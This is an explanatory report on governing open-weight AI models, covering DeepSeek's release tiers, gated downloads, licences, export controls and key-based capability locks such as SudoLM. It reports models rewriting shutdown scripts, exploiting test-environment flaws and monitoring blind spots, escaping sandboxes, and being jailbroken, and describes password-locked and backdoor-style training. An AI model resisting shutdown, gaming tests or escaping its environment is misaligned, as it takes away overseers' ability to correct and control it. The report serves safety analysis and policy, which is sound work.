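A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, released in August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the test. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. These are good terms for a commissioned study, although an evaluator may still hope for more work from the same client.

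Concordia tested five areas, treating biological and chemical risks separately, and compared the model with its predecessor and three competitors: the open-weight GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol. It used black-box testing, sending the model inputs through a programming interface and studying the outputs. This method can compare the model with and without guardrails, but it cannot show what the model would do after someone retrained its weights.

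The result that attracted most attention came from scripted tests of whether the model would resist being switched off. The model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, according to 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*. The press accounts don't give the number of cases, so the difference is hard to judge. The percentages could mean 10 and 3 cases out of 25, or 200 and 60 out of 500, and the smaller sample would be much weaker evidence.

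The meaning of the behaviour is also in some doubt. Concordia found that the model often noticed it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown and of departures from its goals. It also tended to look up answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle to solve. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, likewise stresses that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use. Concordia judged that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods.

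In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported similar findings from separate tests by a Chinese AI-safety group. In those tests, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still switch off shutdown software, exploit blind spots in monitoring and, on long tasks, obey deceptive instructions.

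The shutdown result is a reason for an operator such as the hypothetical hospital to be cautious, but the risk is manageable. The hospital would receive the model without DeepSeek's filters, so the higher figure applies. It could add its own filters, but 12% would still be far too high a rate for an important safeguard. A better remedy is to keep the shutdown control on a separate account or machine where the agent has no permission to change anything, so that it cannot rewrite the script even if it tries.

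No such remedy protects other people from a malicious operator, a risk that Concordia's tests of deliberate attacks show more clearly. In an adaptive jailbreak, the attacker keeps changing the approach in response to the model's answers. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks, but a malicious downloader would leave them out.

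Concordia found that cyberattacks were one of the main misuse risks. The model could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it could not independently complete a whole attack on a real online target. In biology, it beat human baselines on some measures and could help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It was weaker than its predecessor at covert manipulation, and people could detect its attempts more easily.

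In all five areas, its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models, so it would seem to be L1 in every area under the definitions DeepSeek published the following week. Concordia warned, however, that lower dangerous capability does not imply lower risk in deployment. The model broke safety rules far more often without guardrails than with them, which a capability ranking would not have shown. DeepSeek's second question, about inclination, could alert the committee to such behaviour, but the tier depends mainly on the model's capability relative to others. An L1 model that often resists shutdown would not need the committee's approval unless the ordinary safety assessment flagged a problem.

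### Releasing a model in stages

Under the policy, DeepSeek must consider a staged release for an L2 model but need not choose one. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems before each new step. Casper and colleagues also discuss this approach as a way to manage the risks of open weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions between February and November.

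DeepSeek might first release Heron as a hosted service and examine the logs for several weeks. It could then give the weights to a few outside laboratories under contract to attempt hostile retraining, which black-box tests leave out. DeepSeek would publish the weights only after this stage. If the laboratories turned Heron into a much better hacking tool, DeepSeek could still offer Heron only as a hosted service.

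The early stages provide evidence about how people use a model, which no laboratory test fully reproduces, but this evidence is mostly about a model with its filters on. People who intend to retrain Heron in private have no reason to reveal their plans while DeepSeek is watching, so a hosted period with few signs of misuse provides little evidence about them. The outside laboratories would have to supply that evidence, but a leak from them at this stage would have the same effect as publication.

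Staging also changes which models Heron is compared with. Rivals will probably publish stronger models during the months that Heron is hosted, so Heron may fall from L2 to L1 before the stages are complete. If the marginal-risk argument is right, the delay is useful because Heron reaches the public only when it adds little risk. But if the objection about the rising bar is right, the delay only allows Heron to be released under weaker standards.

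*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report on open-weight AI, also proposes tiers, and ties a model's degree of openness to a risk assessment and to evidence that the model is safe. This is closer to DeepSeek's red-line analysis than to its comparison with rivals. Under a strict version of such a rule, the rival's release would leave Heron's tier unchanged, because it would provide no new evidence that Heron was safe. This approach requires the developer to have a defensible measure of absolute risk for every model. DeepSeek avoids this at L1, where it only has to show that something stronger is already available. Comparing two models on the same test is much easier than estimating how many successful attacks either would cause.

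### Whether withholding weights helps defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in July 2026 that restricting open models hurts defenders. DeepSeek's policy takes the same concern into account. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines, and the open-source community can build safety tools with it. DeepSeek counts both as benefits when it weighs a release.

Withholding a model's weights can hurt defenders, such as a hospital's security team. The team may want a model to search the hospital's record system for flaws, but patient data rules can prevent it from sending the system's files to an outside company. A downloaded model would solve this problem. If DeepSeek withholds its best model, the team has to use a weaker one or seek restricted access elsewhere. Under the criteria Anthropic used for Project Glasswing, a medium-sized hospital might never have been near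 the top of the list for access. Meanwhile, criminals can use stolen accounts, jailbreaks or the strongest open model available.

The usual reply is that DeepSeek cannot take a model back after publishing its weights, even if the fears about it prove correct. If it holds Heron back for six months and finds that the fears were exaggerated, it can still publish the weights then. Waiting keeps both options open, which is very valuable when nobody knows how people will modify a model.

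Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because if criminals break into a hospital during those six months, its patients' data cannot be made secret again. So the reply is strong only if somebody uses the time well. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers can use an open model to exploit them. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. A delay helps much less if only a few large organisations receive the model, because smaller ones will still have unpatched systems when the weights are released.

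Saxe's position is harder to defend in biology. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days and send the correction to millions of machines. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and there may be no equivalent repair for a new toxin. Defenders gain less from immediate access, and a mistake could kill many more people. Because DeepSeek grades each area separately, its committee can accept more risk in one than in another.

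A decision to withhold a model's weights applies to every user and every use. If a future model is L3 in biology and DeepSeek finds no safety margin, the security team loses the downloadable version, and so do radiologists who only want help with their reports. As ChinaTechNews notes, organisations that run models locally would then depend on earlier or lower-risk releases. DeepSeek could avoid this by removing the dangerous capability and publishing the rest, provided that people who download the model can't restore the capability by retraining it.

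## Gated downloads, licences and withdrawals: what can be tightened after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still choose who may download them and on what terms, and can change these choices later. It has the most control before someone downloads the files and much less afterwards.

### How a gated download works

Many developers publish open weights on Hugging Face's website. Anyone can normally download the files, but a publisher can gate a model by requiring users to request access. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then share their username and email address with the publisher, who can ask further questions. Many publishers also ask users to accept a licence. Access goes to individuals and never to a whole organisation, so an engineer at the invented hospital would have to apply individually.

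The engineer logs in and requests access in a browser. If the publisher has chosen automatic approval, the files become available at once, as Hugging Face explains for gated datasets, which follow the same procedure. Automatic approval records who agreed to the terms but excludes nobody. With manual approval, the request waits until the publisher accepts or rejects it, and a rejected user cannot apply again.

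To fetch the files with a program, the engineer also needs an access token, a secret string that identifies the account. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes fine-grained tokens, which again apply least privilege by giving access only to specific resources, such as one model. A thief who copied such a token from the hospital's server could download that model but could not reach the engineer's other projects.

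According to Hugging Face, the publisher can reject a user at any time, even one approved automatically, or cancel the approval and return the user to the waiting list. The website then blocks that account from downloading the files. The engineer can no longer fetch a new version or replace a damaged file, but the model on the hospital's server keeps running because it doesn't need the website. The same is mostly true on a rented server. *Deploy gated model*, a customer guide from the cloud company Exoscale, explains that Exoscale needs the token only to import the model and then uses its own stored copy.

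A publisher that finds a serious flaw can email everyone on the list of approved users. This helps protect honest operators, such as the hospital, but does little about dishonest ones, because a username and an email address are much weaker evidence of identity than the photo ID that Anthropic requires for its lowest cybersecurity tier.

### What a licence adds

A licence sets conditions that continue after the download. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek mostly uses, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so using a model for fraud would not breach it. Other licences list forbidden uses. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, came with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must pass on the same restrictions.

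The licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the licensor has no connection to private copies, so it cannot use this right to tighten permissions on them as risk changes.

Normally only the licensor can enforce a licence. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic image is not a party to the licence and has to rely on other laws. To enforce it, the licensor must discover the breach, identify the operator and find a court with jurisdiction over them. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the licensor can still sue for breach of contract, but a person who got the files from someone else may never have agreed to a contract.

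Under its Llama licences, Meta can end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms, and they must then delete the files. A hospital would probably comply, because it has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, but someone already committing fraud has much less reason to.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It read applications before sending the files, and gave access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

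About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass it on to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta asked sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies and links, and kept the application process going.

The removals made the files less visible on mainstream websites but did not stop people from copying them. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest model on an ordinary laptop. Meta could still refuse applicants, but they could now get the weights elsewhere. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses.

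Meta's gate depended on every recipient keeping the files private. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so a leak is more likely than not. Careful vetting lowers each person's chance of leaking, but each new approval raises the overall risk. The staged release that DeepSeek's policy contemplates has the same problem, although giving the weights to a handful of laboratories under contract is much safer than giving them to a thousand individual researchers.

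### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 under a licence that let anyone use it, subject to restrictions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding hundreds of confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection of image links from which the developers had drawn training data. It recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless those models had safeguards.

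Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in late August 2024, eight months later. It described the deletion as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so the Stanford report may not have been the reason. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working unless they already had a stored copy. Other users soon uploaded a copy of the files to Hugging Face, and developers could fix their programs by switching to the new address.

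The removal did not affect existing copies or the many modified versions that people had already made. It came nearly two years after publication, when the model was already a standard base for other people's work. Removing it earlier would have stopped more downloads, but the reason for doing so emerged only after outsiders examined the training data.

### Signals that remain after release

Developers need some evidence that the risk has changed before they tighten access. Developers of open weights have several sources of evidence, but all are much less informative than the logs of a hosted model.

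Download counts are the easiest usage data to collect, but they are only a rough guide to popularity. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a testing program that fetches a model every night can add hundreds of downloads, while a hospital that downloads it once and serves 10,000 employees for three years adds one. Copies passed on through BitTorrent or a portable disk aren't counted. Download counts also don't show what people do with the model.

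Published derivatives are more informative because people often describe what they changed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a figure of more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A developer can search such a collection for versions with refusals removed, as Casper and colleagues did when they counted thousands. If the number rose quickly after a release, the developer would have good reason to hold back the next model. But someone who retrains a model to commit a crime is unlikely to publish the result.

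Incident reports come closer to measuring actual harm. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. It also reports that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. Both cases are known because researchers wanted to publicise them. A company whose network has been attacked may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

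Researchers can also trace where a model came from. Two models trained separately from random starting points have very different weights, but a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its original, so comparing the files can show whether one was derived from the other. If only the outputs are available, a developer can test for an unusual response that it trained into its model beforehand. In 2024 the Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 found that a newly published American model, Llama3-V, could read ancient bamboo-slip characters much as theirs could, a skill they had taught their model using unreleased scans. The American team withdrew its model.

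Tracing of this kind can show whose model a suspect copy is, but only if investigators can inspect its files or send it questions, and they can do neither when it runs on a private server. Heavy retraining can weaken a trained-in response, and comparing weights does not help if someone has trained a new model on the old one's answers. A publisher could give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it could trace a leaked file to its source. That might deter an approved researcher from leaking, but the publisher still could not recall a file once it had leaked.

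### The NTIA's plan to watch and then act

If private use is largely invisible, a government that wants to prevent harm has to act on evidence available before a release. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a system for doing so. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and act if the additional risks substantially outweighed the benefits. NTIA concluded in its *Recommendations* that there was too little evidence at the time either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later.

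For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. For example, they might track how well models help with laboratory work and agree in advance on the score at which they would consider restrictions. Responses would range from limiting the supply of dangerous physical materials to allowing only hosted access to a model. The government could also require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites.

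The NTIA's plan relied on a "policymaking runway", which it defined as the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. Officials could test the closed models to forecast what open models would later be able to do. They had to act within the runway because a capability may be impossible to remove from circulation once one open model has it.

Governments may have only months to act before a dangerous capability in closed models reaches open-weight ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. In that time, a government would need to notice the capability, decide that it was dangerous, write a rule and persuade other countries to do the same. This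 is hard to imagine unless most of the work is done beforehand, which is the reason for setting thresholds in advance.

The United States did not build the system that the NTIA described. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule did not apply to published weights. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's report that same month. His administration then rescinded the export rule two days before it was due to take effect, as Cheung and Wang recount.

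*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes an assessment of recent Chinese models by the US and UK governments. They rated the models' offensive cyber abilities significantly behind those of the top American models, and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. People could already download the models, so the tests could inform a warning or a later decision but could not give officials time to prepare before release.

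### The dispute over American risk reviews

In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the resulting framework provided for a 30-day review and applied only to closed models. The framework explicitly did not restrict open models after their release. It also did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so it had no equivalent of the NTIA's thresholds.

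The exclusion looked unsettled from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether officials had made the change.

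MacCarthy's case for including open models in pre-release review starts from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got out of a misconfigured test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test that version less when more people will be able to alter it. This seems right, since the developer can still withhold the weights if the review happens before release.

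Critics reply that reviewing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or training another model on their outputs. But a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close the account, which weakens the comparison. A better answer would be for reviewers to retrain the model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and assess the retrained model instead of reviewing its safeguards.

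MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail, and argues that criminals would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach both. The LLaMA leak is a counterexample for downloads, because people could get the weights through BitTorrent. A ban could still push a model out of ordinary commerce. MacCarthy compares this to other illegal goods ending up on the dark web, where most companies and casual users will not look. However, some of the people the ban is meant to stop would look there.

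### Export controls on hosting and computing

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The June order against Anthropic had an obvious chokepoint because the company ran the servers. With open weights, a government has to find another company that the user still depends on, such as a download platform or a business that rents out computing power.

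The Trump administration had considered several such measures against Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). One would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for breaches. A cautious cloud company would probably decline. Another was the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying a named foreign organisation without a licence. Lawfare reported that after the release of Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

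*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List. Washington was relying on narrower steps, including bans on government procurement. In November the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Those rules control computing power, which people need for any large model, wherever they got the weights.

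The effect of limiting computing power depends on the size of the model and what the user wants to do with it. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, so a criminal who wants to serve thousands of customers might have to rent servers from a company that can refuse. A criminal who needs only a few hundred answers can use a slower machine or a smaller model. A well-funded gang could also buy a server like the one in Bonn.

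In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A government that waited for the courts to settle this might run out of time to act.

### China's move towards tiers

The Chinese government is better placed to act before publication. Hedlin says most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Webster thinks the government could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. It had allowed the releases up to Kimi K3. In July, Xi Jinping endorsed openness but also called for stronger measures against loss of control, and Webster concludes that the government had not decided how to balance the two.

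Cheung and Wang see opinion moving towards graded controls. At a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed a filing procedure for basic open-source technology, with security assessment and export controls for frontier technology. Developers would in principle withhold core technology that bears on national security, or open it only within strict limits. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose published weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, this ban would cover nearly every capable model, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Concordia tested.

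None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August, though the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. DeepSeek's December policy also has three tiers, but the company's own committee makes the decisions.

China also has reasons to keep publishing open weights. They win foreign users for Chinese technology and let Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces run models offline. Webster adds that officials may expect American companies, which are roughly six months ahead, to meet any new danger first, giving Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. Beijing would then be relying on the same kind of lead time as the NTIA's runway. That lead time helps only if the American companies recognise the danger and disclose it quickly, and if the gap does not close first.

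### Stopping downloads, hindering use and disabling copies

Measures taken after a model's release can affect new downloads, the difficulty of using the model and the copies people already have. The same measure can have a large effect on one of these and none on another, but news reports often don't distinguish between them when they describe a model as "banned" or "taken down".

| Measure | New downloads | Difficulty of use | Existing copies |
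|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher revokes one user's approval | Blocks that account on that page | The user has to find updates elsewhere | Keep working |
| Publisher deletes the download page | Ends the official source; mirrors may remain | Breaks programs that fetch the files from that address | Keep working |
| Licensor ends a user's licence | No technical effect | Continued use carries a legal risk | Keep working unless the user deletes them |
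| Government bars platforms from distributing the model | Pushes people to foreign sites or BitTorrent | Makes updates and modified versions harder to find | Keep working |
| Cloud companies refuse to run the model | No direct effect | Raises the cost, most of all for large models | Stop on those companies' servers; keep working on private ones |

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can help someone attack hospital networks, so it deletes the download page and ends every licence. A hospital that complies erases its copy and has to pay for a replacement, but a fraudster who already has the model keeps running it. If mirror sites also remove the model, a teenager who reads about the discovery a week later may give up after an hour of searching. That is a real benefit if many potential attackers are no more persistent.

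The authorities could disable the fraudster's copy only by finding and seizing the machine, unless the developer had originally released the model in a form that runs only on hardware that can block it.

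## SudoLM: a password in the prompt

A developer can also build a permission into the model itself, so that every copy has it. One way is to train the model to answer certain questions only when the prompt contains a secret string, or key. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for medical knowledge and for facts about invented authors. The name comes from sudo, a Unix command that gives authorised users an administrator's rights.

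Liu and colleagues object that ordinary safety training treats everyone alike, so a model that won't discuss prescription drugs with a teenager also won't discuss them with a pharmacist. Separate models for professionals and the public would take more work to train and maintain. They expect a filter on a single model's answers to refuse too often, because the model would mix restricted and unrestricted material in one answer and the filter would have to reject all of it.

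### Training the lock

SudoLM divides what the model has learned into public knowledge, open to everyone, and privileged knowledge, which requires the key. The key is ten tokens (words or fragments of words) drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^51 different keys, so guessing one is infeasible. The key works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Attackers plant backdoors for sabotage, but here the developer uses one to control access.

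Each training example pairs a question with two answers, one to encourage and one to discourage. For a privileged question, the key reverses them.

| Question | Key in the prompt | Answer to encourage | Answer to discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Yes | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Privileged | No | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public | No | Detailed answer | Refusal |

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the encouraged answer more probable and the discouraged one less so, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For any answer, let p be the probability that the model in training gives it and q the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The answer's gain is ln(p/q), which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. If A is the encouraged answer and B the discouraged one, DPO minimises

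loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of A − gain of B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

At the start the two models are identical, so both gains are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes A four times as likely as before and B a quarter as likely, the gains become 1.39 and −1.39. With β set to 0.5, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. SudoLM's full objective adds the loss on privileged questions to the loss on public ones. Because the key is part of the input, the model can learn opposite preferences for the same question. Training changes which answer is likely but doesn't delete the knowledge behind either.

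### One question, with and without the key

One test question came from someone whose teeth felt rough after whitening at the dentist's. The person suspected the enamel had dried out and asked whether to worry and how long the effect might last.

With the key, the locked version of Llama 3 agreed that dehydrated enamel was a possible cause, explained how whitening can produce it and suggested a desensitising toothpaste. Without the key, it apologised and told the person to consult a professional.

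The key has to go in the system prompt, the part of the input where the service's operator puts standing instructions. When Liu and colleagues put it in the user's message instead, a fine-tuned model treated the key as a garbled mixture of Spanish, German, Russian and English and tried to decipher it.

The example also shows how much coarser the medical lock is than Wybitul's content categories. The lock covers all of medicine, including low-risk advice about toothpaste.

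### How well the lock held

Liu and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. For the medical lock, they used about 7,320 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online forum, and kept a fifth of them for testing. To check that the models still answered questions on other subjects, they used another 1,000 questions written by GPT-4.

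The second lock was narrower. It used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. These authors could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, so the researchers first trained each model to memorise the full set. They then locked the facts about 20 authors and left those about the other 180 public.

SudoLM measures access control by precision, the share of the model's detailed answers that it was allowed to give, and recall, the share of permitted questions that received a detailed answer. Llama 3 scored 98.88% for precision, but this score mostly reflects the permitted questions, which made up 4,000 of the 4,400 in the test. The published figures imply that the model gave detailed answers to about 43 of the 400 questions for which it should have withheld them. The same arithmetic gives the failure rates for the other models.

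| Model | Medicine: permitted questions answered | Medicine: locked questions answered without the key | Authors: permitted questions answered | Authors: locked questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 100% | 0.75% | 97.4% | 17% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 100% | 0% | 98.1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 100% | 0.5% | 95.3% | 11% |

Some of the improper answers may have been wrong, since any detailed response counted as an answer. Even so, a failure rate of 11% or 17% would be unacceptable for real personal data. The medical lock probably did better because medical questions are easy to recognise, whereas questions about protected authors look just like questions about unprotected ones.

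The researchers also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens), and reported that every model refused every privileged question. This is hard to reconcile with the models' failures to refuse when the prompt contained no key. Random guessing is also the least likely way for an outsider to get in, because copying a key from someone who has it is much easier.

The locks did little damage to ordinary ability. Llama 3 scored 65.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before the medical lock was added and 63.9% afterward, with or without the key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its score fell from 83.1% to 82.3% with the key and 82.1% without it. Training on the authors lowered scores somewhat more, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same material had a similar effect, so the lock itself was probably not the main cause. GPT-4 graded the locked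 model's medical answers 92.5 out of 100 with the key, against 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same subject without a lock.

### K-OTG: a key for each role

SudoLM has one key and two levels of access, so anyone with the key can use all the privileged knowledge. This fits badly with the principle of least privilege. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) used a separate key for each of three roles: general use, coding and mathematics. The model trains on each example twice, once with the role's key and the proper answer, and once with no key and a fixed marker meaning "blocked".

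K-OTG also scrambles the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before the model chooses its next token. The software reorders the list, flips some of the signs and applies three reflections, and it can reverse every step exactly. For example, moving the last number of (3, −1, 2) to the front gives (2, 3, −1), and flipping the second sign gives (2, −3, −1). Software that knows both steps can undo them. Unless the software undoes the scrambling, the final stage of the model produces nonsense. The server uses a secret of its own to derive a new scrambling for every request, so working out one would not help with the next.

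Khan tested two small models, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. With the right key, the Llama model produced useful output for the role on 93 to 96% of prompts. With another role's key, it did so on 3 to 8%. The tests of ordinary ability used about 20 examples each, too few for firm conclusions. The Llama model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 67% even with the right key, while Qwen's rose from 35% to 40%. Both models produced text about 40% more slowly.

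In normal operation, when a request has no key, the server returns the "blocked" marker without running the model. An ordinary log-in check could do the same, so the scrambling is at most a second barrier.

Khan assumes that an attacker can send any prompt but does not control the server's secret, and that nobody can remove the scrambling step. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-run hosted service. Someone who downloads the weights also runs the software around them, so K-OTG's results do not apply to downloaded weights.

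### The knowledge stays in the weights

SudoLM's lock does not depend on a separate scrambling step, but it is also weak once someone has the weights. The privileged knowledge has to remain in the weights so the model can use it when the prompt contains the key.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues had already studied locks of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), though their aim was to learn whether safety evaluators could find abilities that ordinary prompting misses. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Modest further training without the password often restored most of the locked ability.

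This helps an evaluator who wants to find hidden abilities before a model's release, but it is a problem for a publisher that relies on the lock afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their results depend partly on how thoroughly they had locked the models, so a stronger lock might be harder to break. But Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM only against wrong keys, not against retraining. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, count SudoLM among the designs with this weakness and propose a key that rearranges the weights instead.

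The lock can therefore help a hospital restrict its own staff, although the hospital would have to retest it after any further fine-tuning. It offers little protection against a criminal who downloads the model.

### Several classes of user on a trusted server

The method suits an organisation that keeps the weights on a server it trusts and has several classes of user. Suppose the hospital uses one locked model for both doctors and receptionists. After a user logs in, the server adds the key to the system prompt only if that user is a doctor. Nobody needs to type or see the key. If a doctor's account suddenly sends hundreds of requests at night, the server can stop adding the key from the next request.

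*sudoLLM* (2025), a separate project with a similar name, also avoids a typed password. It adds a subtle signal of the user's role to each query and fine-tunes the model on 6,000 question-answer pairs to respond to that signal. When the model is uncertain, it tends to refuse, consistent with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Even on a trusted server, a trained lock is a poor way to protect individual facts. The hospital can store patient records in a database instead of training the model on them, so the weights can't leak them. The database checks permissions before it releases anything and can delete a single record on request. SudoLM makes more sense for broad knowledge such as medicine, which is hard to store in a separate database.

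The server can also control broad abilities without a password. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for selling features such as mathematics or coding separately. The server identifies the customer in the usual way, then attaches adapters, small sets of additional weights that make the model refuse to provide features the customer has not paid for. This takes about a second at log-in. Customers have no password to share, and the provider trains only one new adapter for each new feature, whereas password locks may need another round of fine-tuning for every new customer or feature. The adapters work only if customers cannot access the weights, which *Locket* assumes.

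A shared password is hard to revoke because the model cannot tell who is using it. Suppose the hospital gives the key directly to 200 doctors and one of them pastes it into a public message. The hospital cannot revoke only that doctor's access, as it could with individual accounts. It has to give everyone a new key and retrain the model to recognise it, because SudoLM learns a single fixed key during training. The server could block the old key in the meantime, but the doctors would have no working key until the retraining was finished.

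Later designs make this easier on a server. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) give each organisation its own key, which a small separate component uses to choose between an adapter that reveals private data and one that masks it. If someone steals the key, the provider replaces it and retrains only that component, not the model or the adapters. The system can't distinguish an authorised employee who misuses the key from one who uses it properly, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave that problem aside.

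None of this helps with a lock on published weights. If someone posts the key to a downloadable model, that key unlocks every copy. The publisher can train a new version with a new key, but the old key will still work on copies people already have.

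## Tiered Language Models: a secret key that rearranges the weights

In June 2026 El Feghali and colleagues, who work at the Montreal research institute Mila, McGill University and the software company ServiceNow, proposed the Tiered Language Model, or TLM. The developer publishes a single set of weights, which runs as an ordinary public model. Applying a secret key moves some of these weights to new positions, without changing their values, to form a second model with extra knowledge or skills. A password in the prompt, by contrast, changes only what the model reads.

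Locking an ability in a TLM is more ambitious than restricting users on a trusted server. A person who downloads the model controls the machine, the software and the weights, but should still be unable to use the locked ability because the download doesn't include the key.

### A toy swap

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, which calculate something from these numbers and add the result to them. A simple example is a model with two layers, one neuron in each, and a single number passing through.

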